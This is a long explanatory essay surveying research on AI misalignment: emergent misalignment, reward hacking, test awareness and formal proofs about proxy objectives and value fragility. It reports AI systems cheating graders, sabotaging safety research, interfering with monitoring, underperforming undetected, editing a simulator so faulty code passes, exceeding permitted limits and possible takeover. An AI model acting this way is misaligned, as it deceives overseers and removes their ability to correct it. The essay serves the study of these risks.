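A model that only cheats on coding tests is mostly a nuisance. The argument for catastrophe becomes more plausible if a fault learned in one place changes behaviour elsewhere. Faults do spread, sometimes harmlessly. OpenAI used a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and this reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins. The trained model learned to mention them, OpenAI used its answers to train newer models, and several versions kept mentioning goblins and gremlins.

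Betley and colleagues found a more worrying kind of spread, now called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned finished language models, training them a little further on a small dataset that taught them to write code with security holes. Afterwards the models also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

The strength of the effect is hard to determine. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies have copied the original method, and that the rates it gives depend on the small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. A model can also look misaligned when fine-tuning has only made it less competent. They tested 8 models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates could behave very differently, which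 a single percentage would not show.

The training data in such experiments fit both a narrow lesson (write insecure code) and a broad one (do harm). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for training runs that learned the narrow task equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, but found no strong examples. They could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become. This suggests that the broad lesson builds on something already in the network. One popular explanation is that pre-training on human writing leaves a model able to play many characters, and that rewarding one kind of bad act strengthens the character who would commit it.

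Researchers chose the bad data in these experiments, and no company would deliberately train a product to write insecure code. A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues is more relevant because it examined a fault that companies introduce by accident. A model learned to reward hack in the kind of coding environments used to train real products. According to Rogero's summary, this drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a company that checked only the chats would have thought the problem was fixed.

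A different remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the scoring is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it develops far less general misalignment, even though it can earn the same reward for the same acts. The damage may therefore come from rewarding disobedience rather than from the cheating itself, since a model that has permission to cheat is still doing as it was told. Nobody understands the mechanism well, and the researchers recommend the method only as one layer of defence. Dubiński and colleagues later found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

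Both results matter for step 2 of the argument. Ordinary training mistakes can produce a broadly bad disposition that nobody intended, but a sentence or two of context can prevent much of the harm. We can't tell from either result whether the disposition would become a stable long-term goal in a more capable system, or whether permission to cheat would still reduce the harm if the model understood why it was getting permission.

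Another 2026 experiment bears on Turner's claim that a system trained on reward need not adopt reward as its goal. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, fine-tuned o3 on different assumptions about what people wanted and what the grading program would favour, then looked at cases where the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. This is compatible with Turner's claim, but suggests that something close to reward sometimes does become the goal.

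### Wrong goals or a "hot mess"?

Reward hacking looks purposeful, but many AI failures look like confusion. An agent makes a baffling mistake, then makes a different one or none when run again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which kind of failure will dominate as models improve. The answer matters because a system that failed at random might cause terrible accidents but would be unlikely to carry out a long plan against humanity.

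They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it is variance because the average answer is correct. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They used versions of this split suited to multiple-choice science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety.

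The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The longer they reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a toy experiment where networks learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a function, making the networks bigger reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

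Error-incoherence, however, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. If bias² falls from 60 to 2 and variance from 40 to 8, incoherence doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while total error drops from 100 to 10. Incoherence can also be reduced by averaging several answers, which in o4-mini cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. An agent in the real world often can't undo an action and try again, but Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help too. The models they tested date from 2025. METR notes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that by early 2026 agents were finishing some easily checked software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Agents were still much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting opponents, all of which a takeover would need.

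A bigger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their tasks had no seriously flawed objective. Bias comes partly from the model failing to learn its training objective and partly from that objective failing to capture what people wanted. They worry that the second part could come to dominate as models become more capable and make fewer other errors. Their coding measure couldn't have detected this because it defined error by failed tests, so a program that cheated its way past every test would have had no error. The study is therefore evidence about how models fall short of a good objective. It doesn't cover reward hacking, in which a model succeeds at a bad objective, as o3 did very consistently.

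The goals seen so far are mostly tied to the task at hand. OpenAI attributes misalignment in coding to models being too eager to finish the task and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or overreached to complete them, or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

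### Is alignment nearly solved?

Some researchers have drawn an optimistic conclusion from this. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current methods would be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

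They argue partly that pre-training on human writing has already given models a good grasp of human values, something many researchers once expected to be very difficult. Garriga-Alonso also argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because such models need enormous capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far advanced smoothly from one to the next.

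Researchers who disagree mostly accept that current models have turned out better than they feared. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, values the chance to improve safeguards step by step, but says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than the people in charge of them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says that methods for overseeing AI have worked better than he expected, but that many things would start to break down with very superhuman models. Stuart Russell believes safe AI is possible but doubts that companies will build it without regulation.

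o3 cheated even though it understood what users wanted. The argument that developers can fix failures over repeated attempts is stronger, but it depends on people noticing the failures. The Hugging Face attack supports both sides. OpenAI missed the warning signs for two months, but it survived the failure, and its next model behaved much better on the relevant tests.

In June, METR wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. METR added that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months later, showed far fewer. This reasoning risks treating both good and bad behaviour as cause for concern, so it needs some independent sign of concealment.

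OpenAI reports that in the simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of runs, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every run where either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. That is decent evidence that Astra's improvement isn't just a response to suspected testing, though the check catches only awareness that a model writes down. Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it can do more without writing anything. When instructed to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already doing this on safety tasks it dislikes. Apollo Research found stated awareness of testing in about half of its samples at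 the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

It would also be unsafe to ignore bad behaviour because the model thought it was in a test. Astra often considered that possibility during the UK institute's hacking challenges, and the institute is still investigating whether this affected Astra's behaviour. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before exceeding their permitted limits.

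## Can a small error in an objective cause an unlimited loss?

Most of the cheating described so far did little lasting damage. The argument for catastrophe requires a stronger claim, that a proxy could be nearly right and still lead a powerful system to destroy almost everything people value. Several groups have proved versions of this claim for simplified worlds, but the relevance of these proofs depends largely on how well their assumptions fit the real world.

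An older, informal version of this idea is the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the familiar form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger. In the regressional form, picking the top scorer on an imperfect test partly selects for luck. In the causal form, acting on something that merely accompanies the goal may leave the goal untouched, as handing out umbrellas won't end a drought. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases may fail in extreme ones. In the adversarial form, other agents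 may exploit the measure for their own ends, which is hard to spot early because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce what people get. The outcome depends on what the proxy gets wrong and what the AI can change.

### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes that people care about, so a state s is a list of L numbers. Its value to people, U(s), rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The AI's proxy includes only some of the attributes,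 and the AI moves the world through feasible states towards the highest possible proxy score.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The AI could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy covers. That would raise the proxy score, so the process could not have settled.

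Whether that final state is bad depends on the numbers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Value is A + B + C + D, and the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the proxy is A + B. Suppose no attribute can go below 0 and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

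| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps the designers at first, then harms them. By the end, they have no diversity or well-being left, but they are only about 12 per cent worse off than at the start.

A different value function gives a much worse result. Value is now −(e^−A + e^−B + e^−C + e^−D), so each attribute matters more as it gets scarcer, and the four attributes can sum to at most 0. The proxy includes only the terms for A and B. The world starts at (0, 0, 0, 0), the best feasible state, with a value of −4.

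| Floor for each attribute | Final state | Proxy (−2 at the start) | Value (−4 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −0.74 | −6.2 |
| −5 | (5, 5, −5, −5) | −0.01 | −297 |

The proxy can't rise above 0, so the AI can raise it by less than 2 points. It still pushes C and D down to the floor, because the proxy leaves them out, and the size of the loss depends on how low that floor is.

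Theorem 2 generalises this second example. Its condition is that, for every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, is compact. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. In the example, a state worth at least −297 can't have any attribute below about −5.7, and since the attributes sum to at most 0, none can be above about 17. If the condition holds, then for every u, every proxy that omits something and every attribute it omits, any low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimisation will push value down to u or lower. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy. Diminishing returns in every attribute, plus a few technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition.

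The loss is unlimited in the sense that it can exceed any amount we name if the floors on the attributes the objective omits are low enough. But in a world where those floors are already set, the loss stops when the omitted attributes reach them.

### How low is the floor?

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can go below 0, and resources allow any combination with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0), for a total value of 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), people lose 1.75 points. If it started at (2, 2), they gain 0.25 points, even though beauty has vanished. The condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether people end up worse off.

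The condition also excludes every value function with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than 0, then every state that C allows is worth at least 0, and the set of those states has no end. Many people would say there is a limit to how bad things can get. If they are right, an unlimited loss is impossible, and the important question is whether optimisation could take us close to the limit.

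Neth proposes a replacement, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that complete optimisation of the proxy leaves people worse off than today. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible states keep some omitted attribute above its floor, and it implies only that the AI will not reach the best outcome.

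In the recommendation example, Actual Balance holds if the system starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), because that state is worth 20 and the best state with no diversity is worth only 17.3. It fails at (1, 1, 7, 7), which is worth only 16, although optimising from there still ends in a loss. So the condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary.

Actual Balance is plausible for human survival. The number of living people cannot fall below zero, and most of us would rank any world without people below the present one. If an AI's objective left people out, and keeping them alive used resources that could raise its score, the AI would finish with nobody alive. The result does not cover an objective that gives people some weight, or one that people's continued existence helps to achieve. Neth also stresses that the result concerns only the long run, not how soon things would start to get worse.

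### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A proxy that includes the right goal can still be harmful because it also rewards the steps towards that goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes them will keep cooking them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

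The model has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. Success takes the AI to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay put or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and then returns the AI to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, which gives an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst is to stay in the instrumental state forever, which gives −1 per step.

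With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, the best policy averages 9.8 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state a reward of 50, because reaching it is a sign of progress. The policy that keeps moving then averages 10.3 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 50, so the AI stays there and people get the worst result this world allows. In the general theorem, the proxy is a blend of the true reward and each state's value, meaning the future reward expected from that state. The AI will choose the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough, however small the share of value in the blend.

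This error is likely in practice because people often judge a situation by where it is heading. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid. If we ask someone to compare two short paths that both stop short of the treasure, they will prefer the one that heads towards it. The usual method of learning rewards from such choices assumes that people compare only the rewards along each path, so it treats approaching the treasure as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose by expected future reward and each comparison covers a single step, the method learns a state's value instead of its reward, even with unlimited comparisons.

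Something similar happened with a real agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent, trained on a reward learned from human choices, climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The theorem covers only the three-state world, and its authors expect their exact definition of the error to be too strict for real cases. They think the problem will arise wherever a large reward can't be collected often but a promising position is easy to return to. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that repeatedly gets a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, because a cured patient would earn it no more reward. Most of the loss in such cases is a benefit that people never receive, as with an agent stuck on a ladder, which is useless but not dangerous.

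### How much would designers have to specify?

The same three researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, later asked in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) how much information it would take to make an objective safe. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

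They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot running an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective would be fully competent, and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Let V̄ be the best value people could expect from a capable agent whose objective contained no information about what they want, and σ̄ the standard deviation of the result. A catastrophe is performance below a safety threshold V†, which lies somewhere between the value of a random objective and that of random behaviour. Their Theorem 1 gives the least information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain:

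information ≥ D / p

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. The outcome used is the one for which this average is highest. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that does so with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. D grows as safe outcomes become harder to reach by chance. The designers must divide by p because they don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to identify enough safe ones that at least one is likely to be available.

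If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most achievable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. If these invented numbers were right, the requirement would not be prohibitive, since developers already train models on far more text than that.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real figures to be far worse. They define an outcome as an entire history of what the AI observes, so describing one might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of them.

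They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks that the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading exceeds a set limit, so the agent raises the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The agent scores very well on the proxy, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could fix this fault once they found it, but the theorem concerns all the faults they haven't thought of.

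The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Under this assumption, an AI that learned it is terrible to poison one city's water would learn nothing about poisoning another's. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes, so that an AI can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The same formula then applies, with p now the chance of reaching the most achievable group. They argue that p would stay tiny, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are about equally achievable, so that either every outcome in the group is achievable or none is. A broad group, such as all the histories in which the grid works and nobody gets hurt, would almost always contain something achievable. With p = 0.5, the bound in the invented example drops from 4 billion bits to 8. The result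 is therefore strong evidence against objectives that can't generalise, but much weaker evidence against a model that has learned human concepts from text.

Their last theorem gives more reason for hope. It adds a penalty for straying from a harmless starting policy, and a number λ that sets how hard the agent optimises the proxy relative to that penalty. However little information the designers can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero will do better than the harmless policy, as long as some of the equally promising harmless policies would turn out better than others. The researchers call this Goldilocks' Law. It matches the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in language models, but it doesn't specify which λ designers should choose.

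### One wrong entry in a table

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) builds on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that human value is fragile. In its model, training guarantees that an AI's values agree closely with human ones, and the AI then gains more and more power to bring about the states it values. The AI's values count as catastrophic if expected human value always falls to the lowest possible level as that power grows without limit, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

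In their railway example, an AI controls two switches as two trains approach a junction.

| Final state | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three states out of four, but it values the crash most. In general, if people consider none of a world's N states perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates an error in even one state. Each extra switch doubles N, so with 20 switches the test would have to rule out even one error among more than a million states. If some states are perfect, the test can tolerate more errors, because a catastrophic AI would have to misjudge every perfect state and at least one other.

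Cross and colleagues prove that if the world varies continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out every catastrophic proxy. Suppose the test samples states at random and passes an AI if its value for a state differs from the human value by more than α with probability less than β. For any α and β above zero, they can construct a catastrophic proxy that passes. They start with human values and add a spike at the worst state, so that the AI ranks that state best, and they make the spike so thin that random sampling will almost certainly miss it.

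They also fill a gap that Neth noticed in the work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who considered only proxies that omit something. They consider an AI that values every attribute people value but trades them off differently. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the feasible states are bounded, such a proxy can drive human value down to some level η exactly when there is an efficient state worth η or less, or such a state on the boundary. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It might serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

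The recommendation example shows how much the loss can vary. The best state there is worth 20. If the proxy is 2A + B + C + D, the AI ends at about (7.6, 3.8, 3.8, 3.8), which is worth 18.9 to people. If the proxy is 2A² + B² + C² + D², it ends at (10, 0, 0, 0), which is worth 10. Both proxies reward every attribute and overweight A, but the first loses about 6 per cent of the best possible value and the second loses half. Neither leads to the worst feasible state, where every attribute is 0, because any proxy that rewards every attribute is higher in other feasible states. Cross and colleagues show that a total catastrophe requires an unusual set of feasible states.

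### From the theorems to the world

Whether an error is small depends on how we measure it. Suppose the proxy is within δ of the true value in every state the AI could reach. The state the AI picks has a proxy score at least as high as that of the truly best state, and each score is off by at most δ, so the true value of the AI's pick is at most 2δ below the best possible. This holds however powerful the AI is. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a more general bound on the loss, based on the proxy's quality, and describes how an optimiser tends to pick an option whose proxy score is too high.

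So each of these disasters requires a large error somewhere. The railway AI is wrong about the crash by the full length of the scale. In the example that ends at −297, the proxy leaves out almost all of that loss. In the three-state world, the error of 51 points is about 5 per cent of the top reward, but more than five times the best policy's average reward. Developers can measure a proxy's average accuracy, but that offers no protection. Accuracy in every state would, but they can't check every state that a superintelligence might find.

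These results also prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spike as unnatural. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, which might make a thin spike at the worst possible state very unlikely. But the probability this preference gives to a particular function depends on how we define simplicity, so we can't yet calculate how likely such a spike is.

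A further assumption is that optimisation is extreme. We can see the effect of this assumption by limiting the railway AI's power. One of Cross and colleagues' optimisers multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kg), where g is the value the AI gives the state and k is the AI's power, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the crash has a starting probability of one in a million and the other three states are equally likely.

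| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.67 |
| 10 | 7 in a million | 0.87 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.0006 |

The same flawed values that are useful at moderate power are disastrous at high power. An operator who watched only the average result up to k = 10 would see steady improvement. A superintelligence would presumably optimise much harder than any current system, but nobody knows where on such a scale it would fall, or how rare the worst states would be before optimisation.

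Maier and colleagues accept that extreme optimisation is the danger. They argue that some gap between proxy and goal is unavoidable, and that strong optimisation could turn this gap into a loss of control if capable AI agents also seek power. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The formal results they draw on are more mixed than this suggests, because the harm depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extremely good outcomes. If they are, most of the very highest scores will come from errors.

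The theorems also assume that the AI keeps maximising a fixed objective. Companies replace their models and revise their training every few months. Marklund and colleagues also note that a deployed system with frozen weights isn't explicitly optimising any objective. It might still behave as if it were. They leave open the question of when such a system is safe.

### Changing the objective, or optimising less

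Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain from an incomplete proxy if they keep revising it. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value it gives per unit of the shared resource it uses. At the start of the recommendation example, the sensitivity of A and B is 0.5 and that of C and D is about 0.07, so A + B is a good proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop. Each step is an improvement if the designers always choose the most sensitive attributes for the proxy, and the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. If the AI can be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in its score, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

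Another option is to forbid the AI from changing any attribute that its proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. If people also update the proxy regularly, the AI eventually reaches the best feasible state, provided the proxy always pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that they were using a proxy because they couldn't. An attribute that nobody has thought to list is also hard to hold constant.

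Van Roy suggests that the AI should do some of this work by asking questions. The genie who granted King Midas his golden touch could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" Such questions would help most with mistakes that people recognise when someone points them out.

Designers could also build an AI that doesn't look for the best action. Jessica Taylor proposed such a design, called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the things a human might do, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very probably safe, but a search for the apple with the most extreme value of some quality might find the rotten one.

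With q = 1 per cent, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If the probability of a disastrous action was one in a million, it is now at most one in 10,000. That may be acceptable for a single decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Designers also need to find a distribution they can trust, and a system that stays close to ordinary human actions may never find the extraordinary ones people wanted from it.

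*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects optimising less in general because that would limit planning and performance too much. It is more favourable to short planning horizons. If developers train an AI on human approval of its immediate steps, and not on what happens much later, the AI has no incentive to learn elaborate schemes. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, this prevented some multi-step reward hacking, including in a coding task.

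Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", is to pursue the best proxy available and stop when things start to get worse. People would only need to tell whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it exactly. That may be difficult when harm takes years to appear or has several possible causes. The AI must also let people switch it off, and Neth thinks getting it to do so is an easier problem to solve than finding the right proxy for every state of the world.

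## How close to human values must an AI's values be?

The theorems on incomplete objectives treat human value as a formula. Nobody can write that formula down, so the question for a real AI is how much its values could differ from ours before the difference became disastrous. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), the best-known pessimistic answer, argues that unless human values shape the future in detail, the future will contain almost nothing worth having.

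### Losing a single value

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind seeks all the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of them. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

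The argument behind these examples runs roughly as follows.

1. Human value has several components that a good future can't do without.
2. These components come from our evolutionary history, and a mind would not acquire them just by being intelligent.
3. A powerful mind that lacks one of them won't add it later, because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has.
4. Such a mind would make the future fit its goals very closely.
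5. So a future under its control would be almost worthless by human standards.

Any successful mind has to try new things, but doing so is useful only up to a point, so boredom is a weaker counterexample to the second premise than it looks. Someone with thirty dinners to eat in a strange town should sample several restaurants and then keep going back to the best one. Yudkowsky expects most possible goal-maximisers to explore efficiently and then repeat the best option they have found. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a newer essay in the online material for the 2025 book, makes a similar case about curiosity.

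Yudkowsky also rejects the charge that he is being parochial. He thinks that if things go right, the future will be a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures we could never understand. But he argues that wanting such variety is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximiser without that value would have no reason to create it.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think every missing value would be fatal. A companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness first among the qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. It adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". So an AI could differ from people in hundreds of ways and still make a decent future, though one that shared almost all their values could make a worthless future if it lacked an essential one.

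### Would a trained AI make that kind of mistake?

Grace objects that training doesn't usually leave things out entirely. Networks that learn faces from photographs almost never forget the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Forgetting boredom is the sort of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, which she suspects was closer to the plan in 2009. A network that learned values from examples would be more likely to get many of them slightly wrong. She asks whether it would ruin the future if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or cared a bit too much about satisfaction relative to joy, and she can't think of any slight error that would be a disaster.

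She adds that human values cover a range. People would probably still disagree after a great deal of reflection, and even one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, its control of the future would be no worse, in expectation, than control by some other human. Someone might still consider that a terrible loss compared with their own ideal future, but the same objection would apply to control by other people.

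Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, notes that the usual argument for fragility covers people as well as machines. The argument applies the extremal form of Goodhart's law to values, so that the best option in an enormous search space by one set of values will be more or less a random option by another, similar set. This implies that one decent person's ideal universe could be nearly worthless to another, which we can take as a reason to doubt the argument or to worry about people too. But Carlsmith also notes that AIs are psychologically much further from people than people are from one another.

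Grace's comparison with faces also has a weakness, because a network that generates portraits produces typical faces, whereas a powerful optimiser searches for whatever scores highest. Carlsmith suspects that creating the most cat-like image possible requires a more accurate concept of a cat than recognising cats in new photographs does. Current models draw quite reasonable cats when asked for such an image. But he thinks a better test might be to search directly for the input that the network rates most highly as a cat, and it's unclear what that would produce.

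So a lot depends on whether AIs would optimise so hard, and Grace doubts this too. A system can push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to achieve it. She imagines an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and makes forecasts, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because it never learned to behave like that. If single-minded systems kept causing expensive side effects, companies would have a reason to prefer this kind, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

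Since Grace wrote this in 2022, companies have built more goal-directed agents, including the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, though even those were far from trying to control everything.

### Alien drives and alien worlds

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer put much weight on near misses. In an online supplement to their book, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they repeat the example of the AI that lacks only a taste for novelty, but they call it implausible as a forecast because engineers who could give a superintelligence every good value except one would almost surely be able to stop it from acting before they had finished. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's comment that current technology is too bad for "that kind of close miss".

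They expect an AI's values to be much further from human ones. They think training will leave it with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward, and that the world that best satisfies those drives will not include flourishing people. Suppose an AI picks up one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like conservationism, so that observers might call it humane. Once it became a superintelligence, it might pursue its odd version of curiosity without any consciousness, and preserve people only after editing them to suit its taste, much as many conservationists might edit agonising parasites out of nature. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* describes a bleaker outcome, in which galaxies are filled with puppet shows. Vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances with exaggerated features that satisfy abstract drives the AI learned in training, and the AI isn't there to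 enjoy them.

On this view, Grace's objection fails because the errors would not be small, which is a claim about what training produces. Carlsmith thinks the claim may well be true, but finds the evidence mixed. As of November 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. He also complains that pessimists tend to count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

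### Three questions about a takeover

In 2024 Carlsmith separated three questions that people tend to conflate when discussing fragility. How good would the world be after an AI took over? Would an AI try to take over if it could do so very easily, by many different methods? Would it try if takeover were difficult?

The fragility thesis is about how good the world would be after an AI won, which was Yudkowsky's original subject. If the thesis is right, almost any AI that won would make a future we'd consider worthless.

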